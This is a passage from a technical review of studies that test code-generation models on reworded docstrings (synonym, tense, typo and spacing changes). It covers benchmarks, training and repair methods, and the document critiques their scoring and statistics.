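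Survey respondents saw an example of each kind of change and were asked whether it could occur in practice. Eighteen kinds passed and seven failed. Synonym substitution was the most widely accepted, with 96.2% of respondents answering yes, but synonym insertion failed. The researchers illustrate insertion with "find discover", the same phrase that Wang and colleagues use. By this survey's standard, synonym insertion doesn't meet ReCode's requirement that changes occur naturally.

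None of the 25 kinds concerns tense. The closest are changes of grammatical person ("replaces" to "replace") and switches between active and passive forms ("are sorted" to "sort").

The researchers wrote software to make the 18 kinds of change and three combinations of them, then applied it to HumanEval and to 427 checked MBPP tasks. Two researchers independently judged whether each result had the intended kind of change and whether the new prompt looked natural. Synonym substitution, which also used WordNet, ranked last of the 21 for naturalness on both benchmarks.

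| Prompts judged natural | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym substitution | 21.3% | 41.2% |
| Average of all 21 | 86.6% | 91.8% |

The pooled average rating of 91.8% hides the fact that more than half of the MBPP prompts with substituted synonyms were unnatural. The survey found that programmers do use different synonyms, but software that picks synonyms from WordNet often doesn't produce the ones a programmer would use.

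The table shows how natural the prompts sound, not the share whose task changed. A sentence can sound odd and still be clear. But the researchers counted wrong senses as unnatural, including the change from "odd" to "queer". The lower figure for HumanEval may reflect its longer descriptions, which average 47 words, compared with 18 for MBPP. The software changes a set share of the eligible words, so a longer description gives it more chances to make a mistake.

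The researchers then corrected every prompt that had failed either check. In the task about odd numbers, they restored "odd" and replaced "product" with "multiplication". At least 129 of HumanEval's 164 synonym prompts needed correction. The corrected test comes much closer to measuring how a model handles genuine synonyms.

Six openly available code models with 6 to 15.5 billion parameters wrote 15 programs for each prompt. The abstract reports drops in pass@1 of "up to 21.2%, and 4.8% to 6.1% on average". All three figures come from one kind of change, which turns an instruction into a question such as "Can you write a python function...?" The 21.2% is InCoder's drop on MBPP, and the other two figures are the six-model averages for HumanEval and MBPP. Across all 21 changes, the average drop was only about 3% on HumanEval and 2% on MBPP.

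The next table gives the average drops for the changes most relevant to synonyms and tense. The figures for questions and for extra spaces between words are published, and the others are calculated from the six models' scores.

| Change | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction turned into a question | 4.8% | 6.1% |
| Extra space inside a word | 5.6% | 1.1% |
| Extra space between words | 1.7% | 0.9% |
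| Synonym substitution, corrected | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Grammatical person | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Active or passive form | 0.6% | 3.8% |

The published table also gives the wrong averages for synonym substitution. It lists the six-model averages as 18.3 on HumanEval and 27.7 on MBPP, which would be drops of more than 40% from the original prompts' 31.8 and 47.1. The six scores in the same column actually average 31.2 and 46.3.

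On HumanEval, the corrected synonyms hurt performance almost no more than an extra space between words did, and on MBPP they hurt it slightly more. Differences this small could easily be noise. Gains on some problems may be hiding losses on others, but there is little sign that a suitable synonym hurts the models' performance more than a trivial change of spacing.

The two verb changes also had small effects, which is consistent with ReCode's small drops for tense. They don't replace a tense test, though, because neither moves an action into the past or future.

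In some of the printed failures, the rewrite kept the task's meaning. One HumanEval task asks for the number of distinct characters in a string "regardless of case". After the software repeated the word "it" in the sentence, StarCoder wrote a program that no longer ignored case. In an MBPP task about whether a number is odd, WizardCoder swapped true and false after the instruction was turned into a question. A programmer would have understood either prompt. However, the models chose tokens partly at random, so a single failed program could have been due to chance.

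*NLPerturbator* makes one version of each prompt for each kind of change and reports ordinary pass@1, which averages over the programs a model writes. If a model writes 12 correct programs out of 15 for a task before rewording and 9 afterwards, its score on that task falls from 0.8 to 0.6. Under ReCode's worst-case rule, a model gets no credit for a task if it fails on any of the five synonym versions.

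InCoder's 6-billion-parameter model took part in both studies and had similar scores on the original prompts in each. Its synonym results are nothing alike.

| Drop for InCoder-6B after synonym substitution | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| ReCode, all five versions must pass | 48.0% | 68.0% |
| *NLPerturbator*, average over 15 programs | 3.1% | −1.0% |

The scoring could explain much of this gap, since an average loss of about 14% per version can produce a 68% worst-case drop on MBPP. The rest could come from the hand corrections or the number of words changed. ReCode also used all 974 MBPP tasks, many of which nobody had checked.

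A direct test of the meaning objection would run the same models on the synonym prompts before and after correction and score both sets the same way. *NLPerturbator* had both sets of prompts but ran the models only on the corrected ones.

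## Training on reworded docstrings and repairing them, 2024 to 2025

Developers can deal with rewording failures by changing the model or by correcting the docstring before the model reads it. *CodeFort*, which shares several researchers with ReCode, takes the first approach and trains code models on prompts altered by ReCode's software. The trained models were more robust to bad synonyms, but the larger ones solved slightly fewer tasks with the original wording.

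### How reworded docstrings enter training

The training data came from the Stack, a public collection of permissively licensed source code. For a random quarter of the code samples, the researchers applied up to two of ReCode's changes, which could affect the docstring, names, syntax or layout.

Rewording a docstring should leave the correct program unchanged, but renaming a variable requires the rest of the program to use the new name. The software marks each altered token to show which kind of change was made, and some training terms depend on those marks.

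Ordinary training teaches a model to predict each token from the ones before it. For a code sample x, the loss is

L(x) = −Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the tokens that actually come next. The simplest way to add reworded docstrings is data augmentation, which replaces some samples with their altered copies, written x̃:

L_aug = Σⱼ [aⱼ L(x̃ʲ) + (1 − aⱼ) L(xʲ)]

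Here aⱼ is 1 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise. When only the docstring is changed, it is still paired with the original function, so the model learns to write the correct program from an altered docstring.

This loss also teaches the model to write bad docstrings, because it rewards the model for predicting the odd synonyms. *CodeFort* adds three terms to avoid this problem and strengthen the training.

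**Masking and batch augmentation.** The masked loss, L_mask, leaves out every token that a docstring rewrite has changed. The model still reads "yield" in place of "given", but it gets no credit for predicting it. The original sample also stays in the batch next to its altered copy:

L_batch = Σⱼ [aⱼ L_mask(x̃ʲ) + L(xʲ)]

**Prediction pairing.** At every token that the two copies share, this term compares the model's predictions for what comes next. If P̃ᵢ is the set of probabilities after the altered text and Pᵢ the set after the original text, then

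L_pair = Σᵢ KL(P̃ᵢ ‖ Pᵢ), where KL(P̃ ‖ P) = Σᵥ P̃(v) log [P̃(v) / P(v)]

and v runs over the possible next tokens. KL divergence is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical. Suppose the original docstring leads the model to give a correct token 80% and a wrong one 20%, while the reworded docstring leads to 40% and 60%. The divergence is 0.4 ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38, and training reduces it by moving the second pair of numbers towards the first. The correct answer plays no part in this term. If the model is wrong after the original docstring, the term encourages the same mistake after the reworded one.

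**Name dropout.** This term hides a random 10% of variable and function names from the model. With a prime marking the predictions made while names are hidden,

L_names = Σᵢ [KL(P′ᵢ ‖ Pᵢ) + KL(P̃′ᵢ ‖ P̃ᵢ)]

It is mainly a defence against renamed variables and functions.

The full method minimises L_batch + L_pair + L_names, with equal weights. For the altered quarter of the data, it needs twice as much memory as simple augmentation because the model must process both copies at once.

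The researchers also tried contrastive learning, which averages the model's internal numbers for a whole sample into a summary h and pulls it towards the summary h̃ of the altered copy:

L_contrast = −log [exp(cos(h, h̃)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(h, h′)/τ)]

The sum covers all the other summaries h′ in the batch, cos is cosine similarity, and τ is 0.05. This loss barely changed overall robustness, and versions that compared tokens or names gave mixed results, so the final method uses none of them.

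### Results before and after training

*CodeFort* used the Python versions of CodeGen with 350 million, 2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The researchers also trained each model on unaltered code from the Stack for comparison. The tests combined HumanEval and MBPP, with five programs per prompt and up to ten versions of each docstring. The table gives pass@1 on the original prompts, followed by Robust Pass across five docstring changes: synonym substitution, both tense changes, back-translation and random inflection.

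| Extra training | 350M | 2B | 6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% / 3.6% | 31.3% / 11.0% | 36.0% / 12.8% |
| Unaltered code | 18.1% / 6.2% | 33.0% / 15.8% | 40.1% / 20.2% |
| Simple augmentation | 18.1% / 7.5% | 31.6% / 17.6% | 37.6% / 20.5% |
| Full method | 18.3% / 9.7% | 31.6% / 19.2% | 37.9% / 23.1% |

Training on unaltered code raised the largest model's Robust Pass by 7.4 points, and the full method added another 2.9. Averaged over the three model sizes, the gains were 4.9 and 3.3 points. The unaltered code contained none of ReCode's rewrites, so familiarity with them can't explain the gain from training on it. Part of that gain probably reflects greater ability, since the largest model also solved more of the original prompts.

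*CodeFort* reports in its abstract that average Robust Pass rose from 14.79% to 21.74%, an average that mostly reflects results on half-written code. Compared with training on unaltered code, the full method gained 3.3 points on docstring changes and 17.9 points on syntax changes, such as inserted code that never runs.

The next table reports synonym and tense changes separately. Each pair of figures gives the score after training on unaltered code, then the score after the full method.

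| Prompt | 350M | 2B | 6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.1% → 18.3% | 33.0% → 31.6% | 40.1% → 37.9% |
| Synonym substitution | 7.0% → 11.2% | 17.4% → 21.2% | 22.1% → 25.1% |
| Past tense | 18.1% → 18.6% | 32.6% → 31.6% | 39.4% → 37.7% |
| Future tense | 17.5% → 18.3% | 32.1% → 31.4% | 39.8% → 37.6% |

Synonym scores improved at every model size, and the 6-billion-parameter model's Robust Drop for synonym substitution fell from about 45% to 34%. Of the 1,138 tasks, that model solved the equivalent of about 34 more under the synonym test but about 25 fewer with the original prompts. It also did worse after tense changes, because those changes had barely lowered its scores to begin with, so the training had little to fix. A programmer who writes ordinary English would be better off with the model trained on unaltered code.

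Masking raised the smallest model's docstring score from 7.5% to 8.1%, while in a separate test the pairing term raised it only from 7.2% to 7.4%. The full method reached 9.7%, so the terms seem to work better together, and these tests don't show that any one of them is the main cause of the gains.

### What "induce" and "yield" show

In the `find_tuples` example, the reworded docstring changed "have" to "induce" and "the given list" to "the yield list". Given this docstring, the 6-billion-parameter baseline model checked only the first number in each tuple, while the trained model checked every number.

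The baseline's program gets two of the prompt's three worked examples right. With k = 5, only (5, 25, 30) starts with a multiple of five, and its other numbers are multiples of five too. With k = 4, the same is true of (8, 16, 4). The program fails only on the example with k = 6. The trained model may have made better use of that example, or of the words "all element", which the rewrite left unchanged.

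This looks more like tolerance of faulty English than a better grasp of the task. "The yield list" has no sensible meaning here, so to succeed the model has to ignore "yield" or guess the word it replaced. The pairing term rewards this by pushing the model to continue as if the docstring hadn't changed. Such tolerance is useful when the rest of the prompt is clear, but it could be harmful if the unusual word defined the task. The researchers chose this single example to illustrate an improvement, so it can't show how often the trained model succeeds through tolerance or through better understanding.

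ReCode's software produced both the training and test rewrites, applying the same synonym list and method of choosing words to different programs. "Given" is common in programming descriptions, so the model may have seen "yield" in its place many times during training. *CodeFort* suggests that its training should carry over to other benchmarks because the Stack contains real programs, but using real programs doesn't make the synonyms any more like those that programmers choose.

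### ReCode in Java, C++ and JavaScript

*A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* extended ReCode to three other languages and tested four older models (two sizes each of InCoder and CodeGen) and two newer ones (Magicoder-S-DS-6.7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct). The older models each solved at most 15% of the original tasks. The smaller InCoder solved only about 2% in Java, so its percentage drops there are almost meaningless.

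The study translated the test sets of EvalPlus, an extension of HumanEval, from Python, raising the average number of tests per task from about seven to more than 700 in each language. With these tests, Magicoder's pass rate on the original Java prompts fell only from 65% to 63%, while its average drop from docstring changes rose from 30% to 33%. Both newer models scored exactly two points lower on the original prompts in all three languages, which is surprisingly uniform for separately translated tests.

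The table gives Robust Drop for the newer models under the stricter tests.

| Rewrite | Magicoder: Java / C++ / JavaScript | Qwen: Java / C++ / JavaScript |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym substitution | 43% / 40% / 49% | 70% / 45% / 48% |
| Synonym insertion | 33% / 30% / 33% | 60% / 39% / 42% |
| Past tense | 19% / 21% / 27% | 41% / 25% / 37% |
| Future tense | 30% / 24% / 31% | 46% / 31% / 37% |

Rabbi and colleagues describe C++ as the language most sensitive to prompt changes overall, but it had the smallest drop in seven of the eight comparisons across these two models and four rewrites. ReCode protects type names, which may have helped with synonyms because C++ has a type called `string`, but this wouldn't explain the tense results.

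The drops from tense changes are far larger than the near-zero drops in ReCode. Some edits were bad enough to cause trouble. In a task about strings that start with "a given prefix", the software treated "given" as a verb and produced "a gave prefix" in the past tense and "a will give prefix" in the future.

The difference in scoring is probably more important. ReCode tests one tense version using greedy decoding, whereas Rabbi and colleagues make five versions for every change and require all five programs to pass. The five tense versions of a docstring should be identical, but Rabbi and colleagues set the sampling temperature to 0.2, although they describe their scoring as greedy, so the model can write different programs from the same text. If it had a 95% chance of solving a task each time, it would have only a 77% chance of solving it five times in a row. That would be a relative drop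 of about 19% from the 95% pass rate on the original prompt, even if the tense made no difference.

The past-tense figures are therefore more useful as a rough baseline for random failures than as evidence about tense. Synonym substitution caused a drop 11 to 29 points larger than the past-tense drop, depending on the model and language. This suggests that synonyms did additional damage, although some of it may come from changes in the task's meaning.

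The average docstring drop for the two newer models was much smaller under a more lenient score from the same study, which counted a task as solved if at least three of the five programs passed. The drop was between 6% and 14% under that score, compared with between 32% and 52% under worst-case scoring.

### Repairing the docstring first

Rabbi and colleagues also tested whether a language model could repair altered docstrings before code generation. They asked Magicoder to correct each docstring's grammar, spelling and typing errors without removing information or adding code. They then put the corrected text back into the prompt, and Magicoder wrote the function. This repair aims to recover the original request, unlike rules that reword sound prompts to raise the success rate.

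The table shows results averaged over all ten docstring changes. The last column, calculated from the published figures, shows how much of the loss the repair recovered.

| Language | Solved with original docstring | Solved with altered docstring | Newly solved after repair | Newly failed after repair | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 55% | 37% | 6.4% | 4.3% | 12% |
| Java | 63% | 42% | 7.4% | 5.8% | 8% |
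| JavaScript | 51% | 30% | 11.7% | 4.6% | 33% |

Repair helped a little in C++ and Java and more in JavaScript. It also caused new failures on 4.3% to 5.8% of all tasks, or roughly 12% to 15% of those the model was already solving, though Rabbi and colleagues call such failures rare. Random sampling could account for some of the fixes and some of the new failures. Running the altered prompts a second time without repair would have shown how many.

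The gains came mainly from repairing surface errors such as stray spaces. Repair did little for synonym substitution and back-translation, which Rabbi and colleagues attribute to the altered text already being grammatical. That explanation fits a swap such as "chain" for "string", but it fits less well with their own example of substitution, "a give prefix", which contains an obvious error. They suggest using the function's signature to help reconstruct the docstring, but they didn't test this.

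The experiment tested repair only on altered docstrings, so it doesn't show how repair affects unchanged prompts. This gap matters because nobody knows in advance which docstrings need repair. A programming assistant would have to run repair on every docstring or use a reliable way to detect errors.

Self-Denoising, another repair method, has the model clean up its own prompt several times before writing the code. Its results were much less consistent when Liu, Yang and colleagues tested it in *Improving Code LLM Robustness to Prompt Perturbations via Layer-Aware Model Editing* (2025). On MBPP prompts with combined typing errors, it raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's pass rate from 19.0% to 44.4%, but on HumanEval prompts with the same kind of errors, it lowered the rate from 30.0% to 1.4%. Liu and colleagues suggest that HumanEval's longer prompts give the model more opportunity to drift from the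 original meaning.

### Editing one layer of the model

Liu and colleagues propose a method called CREME, which changes a small part of the model using just one original prompt and one altered copy. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which passes lists of numbers called hidden states to the next. CREME works in three steps:

1. Run the altered prompt, but replace the hidden states at one layer with those from the original prompt. Repeat this for every layer.
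2. Choose the layer where the replacement restores the most performance, measured as (patched pass rate − altered pass rate) / (original pass rate − altered pass rate).
3. Adjust one weight matrix in that layer so that the altered prompt produces hidden states closer to the original ones.

The last step minimises

Loss = MSE(h_altered, h_original) + 0.1 × MSE(h_new, h_original)

MSE is the mean squared difference between two sets of hidden states. The first part pulls the altered prompt's hidden states towards those of the original. In the second, h_new is the original prompt's hidden state after the edit, so this part penalizes edits that change how the model handles normal wording.

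The tests used CodeLlama-7b and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with 20 kinds of prompt change from *NLPerturbator*. Liu and colleagues edited the model using one task, then tested it on other tasks with the same kind of change. Their main comparison covered two kinds, combined typing errors and missing prepositions. Averaged over both models, both benchmarks and both kinds of change, editing raised the pass rate from about 23% to 37%, compared with 69% on the original prompts. LoRA, which trains small add-on modules, reached 34%.

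In a broader test of 20 kinds of change, including synonym substitution, CREME recovered some of the lost performance for every kind, 30% on average. It recovered the least, 16%, when a whole sentence was reworded. Liu and colleagues report that accuracy on unaltered prompts stayed within 1% of its previous level, a smaller loss than *CodeFort* reports for its larger models.

These recovery figures probably overstate the effect of the edit. Liu and colleagues kept only prompts where the pass rate had fallen by at least 30 percentage points. Because the model samples its tokens, some of those falls were partly due to chance, and the unedited model would probably do better on a second run. This problem affects the comparison between CREME and LoRA less because both methods used the same selected prompts.

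### Separating robustness from familiarity

A fair test of *CodeFort* would use rewordings from a different source, such as the hand-corrected synonyms in *NLPerturbator* or new docstrings by programmers who had never seen ReCode's output. If CodeFort's model still beat the one trained on unaltered code by a similar margin, the gain would be general, but if the advantage disappeared, the model would mostly have learned to handle WordNet's mistakes.

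Researchers could also test for general robustness by keeping some changes out of training. A model trained on typing errors and back-translation, but not on synonym substitution, should still improve on synonyms if it has become more robust in general. A narrower test would exclude only particular word pairs, such as "given" and "yield", from training and then test the model on those pairs. For CREME, researchers could edit the model using a typing error and test it on synonyms.

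A model can become stable under rewording by relying less on the docstring, so the tests should also include small edits that change the required program. In `find_tuples`, replacing "all" with "any" should change the filter, provided that the worked examples change to match. If the model trained on reworded docstrings still required every number to meet the condition, while the model trained on unaltered code switched correctly, the training would have made the model tolerate bad synonyms by weakening its response to words that determine what the program should do.

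## Tests of newer models and reasoning, 2025 to 2026

As of October 2026, tests of synonym and tense changes in docstrings lag well behind the newest models. The multi-language study by Rabbi and colleagues reports separate scores for the two kinds of change, but the newest model it tests is Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. Four studies from 2026 add newer models or new methods, but none reports separate results for synonym and tense changes on code for the strongest models now available, so the evidence on those models is indirect.

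### Writing out the reasoning first

In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. This could help with a bad synonym, because the model can restate the task in clearer words before writing code. It could also hurt, because an early misreading carries over into everything the model writes afterwards. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility*, tested models on reworded docstrings with and without chain-of-thought prompting.

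They used 210 tasks from MHPP (Mostly Hard Python Problems) and 298 from BigCodeBench, whose descriptions are longer and closer to practical programming. They passed over HumanEval and MBPP as too simple. Their software changes only the docstring and leaves the signature alone. Three of its seven changes work on whole words:

- **Synonym insertion** turns "sort" into "sort and arrange".
- **Synonym substitution** turns "find" into "locate".
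- **Inflectional variation** turns "returns" into "returned", which makes it the closest of the seven to a tense transformation.

These examples are much better English than "find discover" or "chain", but examples chosen to define a rewrite may be better than what the software usually produces.

The main comparison covered DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and two sizes of CodeLlama. Each model wrote either code alone or pseudocode followed by code. GPT-OSS-20B, which always reasons first, served as an outside reference. The newest commercial models in the study, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, received only the original prompts.

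Even without rewording, reasoning didn't reliably help. The table gives pass@1 on original prompts at the lower of two sampling temperatures.

| Model and benchmark | Code only | Pseudocode first |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B, MHPP | 17.1% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, MHPP | 25.2% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, BigCodeBench | 7.4% | 10.4% |

The two DeepSeek differences are about eight and nine tasks, so chance could explain much of them. CodeLlama lost more than half of its solved tasks, and Liu and colleagues left it out of their later analyses.

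They found that neither using reasoning nor omitting it was better overall under rewording, though different kinds of change caused different failures with and without it. They describe reasoning as resilient to changes in sentence structure but fragile under low-level noise. This gives little reason to expect reasoning to fix synonym failures in general.

The instructions also make the test easier than ordinary use. Prompts with a reworded docstring include a note that the text may contain flipped capitals, swapped letters, synonym substitutions or paraphrasing, and that the model should infer the intended behaviour. The original prompts have no such note, and a programmer who happens to choose an unusual word wouldn't add one. Any measured drop therefore combines the effects of the rewording and the note, and the note presumably makes the drop smaller.

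### Whether hesitation predicts failure

Pass rates can't show where a model went wrong, so Liu and colleagues also recorded the probabilities behind each token. They used two measures of uncertainty:

Entropy = −Σᵢ p(i) log₂ p(i)

Probability differential = p(most likely token) − p(second most likely token)

If a model gives one token 80% and another 20%, the entropy is 0.72 bits and the differential is 0.6. If it gives them 50% each, the entropy rises to 1 bit and the differential falls to 0. High entropy and a small differential both mean the model is close to choosing a different token.

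Uncertainty early in the output was a poor predictor of failure. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed program had more early uncertainty than a randomly chosen working one, was between about 0.55 and 0.60, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. A programming assistant that used early uncertainty to detect failures would therefore miss many of them and raise many false alarms.

They also measured where uncertainty first jumps relative to three points in each output: the start of the code, the first mention in the reasoning of a name that the code uses at least twice, and the first structural keyword in the code, such as one that opens a loop. The distance from a point A to the first jump S, in an output of T tokens, is (S − A)/T. If the code starts at token 150 of 400 and the jump comes at token 170, the distance is 0.05.

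This analysis covered 325,120 outputs from DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder. When rewording disturbed the marked points, the reasoning tended to get longer, branch into alternatives or become too simple. These patterns often occurred alongside failure. The marked points are only reference positions, so the association doesn't show that a disturbance there caused the failure.

One printed example shows why changes in reasoning need a separate check against the tests. The MHPP task `rank_task` gives each job a start time and a processing time, and asks for the order in which to run them, always choosing the shortest of the waiting jobs. With the original docstring, Qwen2.5-Coder put every job into a queue sorted by processing time. With random capitals in the docstring, it wrote a simulation that tracks the current time. Liu and colleagues say this small change redirected the model's reasoning.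 They may well be right, but the model was also choosing tokens partly at random, which could also explain the difference.

As printed, both programs are wrong. The first ignores start times. Given a 5-unit job that starts at time 0 and a 1-unit job that starts at time 3, it runs the second job before it has arrived. The second program never removes a finished job from its list, so its loop never ends. The change in capitalization came with a different algorithm, but it didn't turn a working program into a broken one.

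### Copying the damage into the code

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) report a much larger drop. They applied automatic changes to eight well-known benchmarks, including HumanEval, on which they tested two openly available models. The table gives the share of tasks solved.

| HumanEval prompt | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.2% | 47.6% |
| Word-level changes | 0.9% | 1.8% |
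| Padding at the start and end | 30.7% | 36.8% |
| Added text, such as a persona or an emotional phrase | 17.8% | 40.2% |

After the word-level changes, both models solved an average of three tasks or fewer out of 164. The changes were typing errors, missing stop words, stray spaces, merged words and split words, and none involved a synonym.

Romanou and colleagues attribute the collapse to copying. When the software split words in the prompt, the models also split words in their code, producing lines such as `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`. Python can't run this line, but without the stray spaces it would correctly return the decimal part of a positive number.

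A model that misunderstands a synonym, such as by taking "chain" literally, would instead write valid code for the wrong task, as CodeGen-16B-mono did after ReCode's typing errors in `truncate_number`. A pass rate alone combines the two kinds of failure, but checking whether each program is valid Python before running the unit tests would easily separate them.

The test itself may also have contributed to the HumanEval collapse. ReCode protects the names of functions and variables, but Romanou and colleagues mention protection only for material such as equations. If their software also split an argument's name in the function signature, the signature would be invalid and the program would fail even with a correct body. Their check on meaning doesn't settle this, because it covered only items from multiple-choice benchmarks. In that check, a language model judged that 99.8% of 2,400 altered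 items kept the information needed to answer.

The original scores, 37% and 48% in Python, are also surprisingly low for models of this size. Magicoder, which is several times smaller at 6.7 billion parameters, solved 65% of HumanEval tasks in Java in Rabbi and colleagues' study. The setup probably caused some failures, for reasons such as output format, even before the prompts were changed.

### GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5

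Romanou and colleagues tested two commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on six multiple-choice benchmarks but not on code. One of the changes they made to the questions, lexical paraphrase, alters a question's vocabulary and is the study's closest equivalent to synonym substitution. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases with the whole question as context, which avoids the errors of a WordNet lookup. Of the paraphrases that three annotators rated, about 98% scored 4 or 5 out of 5.

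The next table gives the loss in average accuracy, in percentage points, without worked examples in the prompt.

| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical paraphrase | 0.1 | 4.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Spaces around punctuation | 0.2 | 3.7 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Stop words removed | 4.6 | 8.3 | 5.1 | 7.0 |
| Typing errors | 4.3 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Suitable synonyms lowered the scores of three of the four models by less than one point. This agrees with *NLPerturbator*, where hand-corrected synonyms did little more damage to code than an extra space did. GPT-5 lost almost five points, but it also lost 3.7 from spaces around punctuation, which leave every word intact. Only about one point of its loss can therefore be attributed to the synonyms themselves. It ran with minimal reasoning, so these results don't measure how it performs with more.

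These results probably understate the risk of using synonyms in a docstring. A multiple-choice question supplies the possible answers, and a slightly wrong word rarely makes another option correct. With a docstring, the model has to produce the whole answer, and a single word in the docstring can determine what the correct answer is. GPT-4o may also have made the questions easier by putting them into standard language, a possibility Romanou and colleagues raise.

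Romanou and colleagues tested reasoning only with Claude Opus 4.5, using typing errors, missing stop words and extra spaces. Reasoning reduced the average loss from 2.79 points to 2.38. They report this as a relative reduction of 17%, but the two figures give 15%. The changes also lowered the quality of the reasoning, as rated by GPT-5, and better reasoning was associated with correct answers. For this model, reasoning raised accuracy more clearly than it reduced sensitivity to the prompt.

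### The smallest change that causes a failure

In *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026) looked for the smallest change in wording that makes a model fail, using a method they call scenario domain analysis. Most rewording tests make a fixed number of changes and count the failures.

Let t be the original description and d(x, t) the distance of a reworded version x from it. The method defines two quantities:

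Δ(t) = the smallest d(x, t) at which the model fails

∇(t) = the largest d(x, t) at which the model succeeds, with no failure at any smaller distance

Suppose a task has versions at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the model first fails at 0.3. Then ∇ is 0.2 and Δ is 0.3, even if the model would succeed again at 0.4. The two numbers differ because words can only be replaced whole, which leaves gaps between the distances. The model's scores are the averages of ∇ and Δ over all tasks.

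The software finds them in four steps:

1. Replace up to five words in the description, choosing from the five nearest neighbours of each word in GloVe, a set of word embeddings built from how often words occur together.
2. Calculate each version's distance from the original with one of ten measures.
3. Give the model the original description, then the versions in order of distance, starting with the nearest.
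4. Stop at the first program that behaves differently from the one the model wrote for the original.

GloVe neighbours are an even less reliable source of synonyms than WordNet. The four nearest to "character" are "characters", "protagonist", "portrayed" and "portrays". In one printed version, the requested program is "to replace a specified protagonist while another character". Paul and colleagues accept such sentences because, they argue, people also misuse words, but few programmers would make this mistake. The stopping rule also counts some improvements as failures, because it treats any change in behaviour as a failure, even when a new wording leads the model from a wrong program to a correct one.

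The experiment used 900 Java tasks and four models: Gemini Pro 1.0, Codex, Llama2-13B and Falcon. None is close to current models. Paul and colleagues conclude that a model will, on average, write an incorrect program after two to three words change. That number is the average count of replaced words at the first failure, so it depends on how the software sorts the versions.

| Versions sorted by | Codex | Gemini Pro 1.0 | Llama2-13B | Falcon |
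|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of meaning, scored by a RoBERTa model | 2.03 | 2.73 | 2.43 | 2.03 |
| Number of word edits | 1.42 | 1.33 | 1.09 | 1.14 |

Sorting by word edits puts versions with one replaced word before versions with two, so the second row better measures how many replacements it takes to make a model fail. An average of 1.09 means that a single replaced word made Llama2-13B fail in at least 91% of the tasks, compared with at least 58% for Codex.

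The result overstates the risk to a programmer who writes one description, because the software keeps trying versions until one causes a failure. With this sorting, it queried the models about 14 or 15 times per task. If every version had the same independent chance of causing a failure, that chance would be about 7%. The programmer would face roughly that chance, or less if the wording is sensible. The search is biased towards misleading words, as an adversarial attack is, even though it doesn't choose words by their effect on the model.

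The software also generated too few versions to guarantee that it found the smallest failing change. The proof that the method finds this change requires every version up to that distance. The textbook tasks average about 17 words, and five alternatives for each word would give 3,400 versions with two replacements. The experiment averaged 236 versions per task in total, so the published distances could be too large.

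Models were less robust on tasks with more complex reference solutions and on topics such as multi-threading and data structures. This fits the idea that rewording mostly causes failures on tasks a model could barely solve with the original wording.

### Rewording failures into successes

Rewording should sometimes be able to repair a program as well as break one. In *From Failing to Passing*, Akli, Akli and colleagues (2026) developed rules for making such repairs. Each rule describes a pattern in the text, a small edit and any exceptions. One rule replaces mathematical symbols with plain English, so "1 ≤ n ≤ 10⁵" becomes "n is at least 1 and at most 100000".

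The search began with six handwritten rules. A language model edited the rules after seeing which tasks they helped or harmed. Other steps deleted a rule or combined two sets. Most new sets were kept only if the code model solved at least one more task with them than with their parent set on a fresh batch of 40. After ten rounds, the researchers chose the best set using separate tasks and tested it on 300 more from each of two benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and APPS. GPT-4o-mini applied the rules, and the code models didn't change.

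The table shows how many originally failed tasks each model solved after the rules reworded the description, without any error messages from the tests.

| Model | LiveCodeBench | APPS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 23 of 194 (11.9%) | 22 of 268 (8.2%) |
| Codestral-22B | 41 of 190 (21.6%) | 35 of 253 (13.8%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26 of 72 (36.1%) | 30 of 108 (27.8%) |

Claude Haiku 4.5, the newest model in these studies with results for reworded coding tasks, received the rules developed for Codestral. It had solved 228 of the 300 LiveCodeBench tasks from the original descriptions, and rewording added 26, so the rules are useful for models other than Codestral. Claude Haiku 4.5 evidently had the ability to solve those 26 tasks, but the original descriptions kept it from doing so.

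Part of the gain would probably have come from almost any rewording. Akli and colleagues retried only failed tasks, so the counts include every lucky success and leave out any working program that the same rules would have broken. ReCode gives a rough idea of how large this effect is. When only the style of the function's name changed, CodeGen-16B-mono solved 35 of the 578 MBPP tasks it had failed, or 6%. The models and tasks differ, so the 6% can't be subtracted from the 8.2% for Qwen2.5-Coder on APPS, but it is not far below it.

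Akli and colleagues compare the rules with rewriting based on error messages. With the rules, Codestral solved 41 previously failed tasks on LiveCodeBench, against 37 with three rounds of rewriting based on error messages. On APPS it solved 35 with the rules and 38 with error messages, although the study reports that the rules did better on both benchmarks. Paraphrasing the failed tasks without any rules would be a better control.

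The rules do more than swap words, which limits what their success implies about synonyms. In the printed example, Codestral failed a task that asks for the sum of all the numbers contained in a string of digits. The original description gives the goal only as a summation formula in raw typesetting code. The reworded one adds "Find the sum of f(i, j) for all valid pairs" before the formula, and the new program passes. The added sentence explains the existing requirement without adding a new one. A person who struggles with formulas might need the same help, so the example is weak evidence that the model depends on superficial wording.

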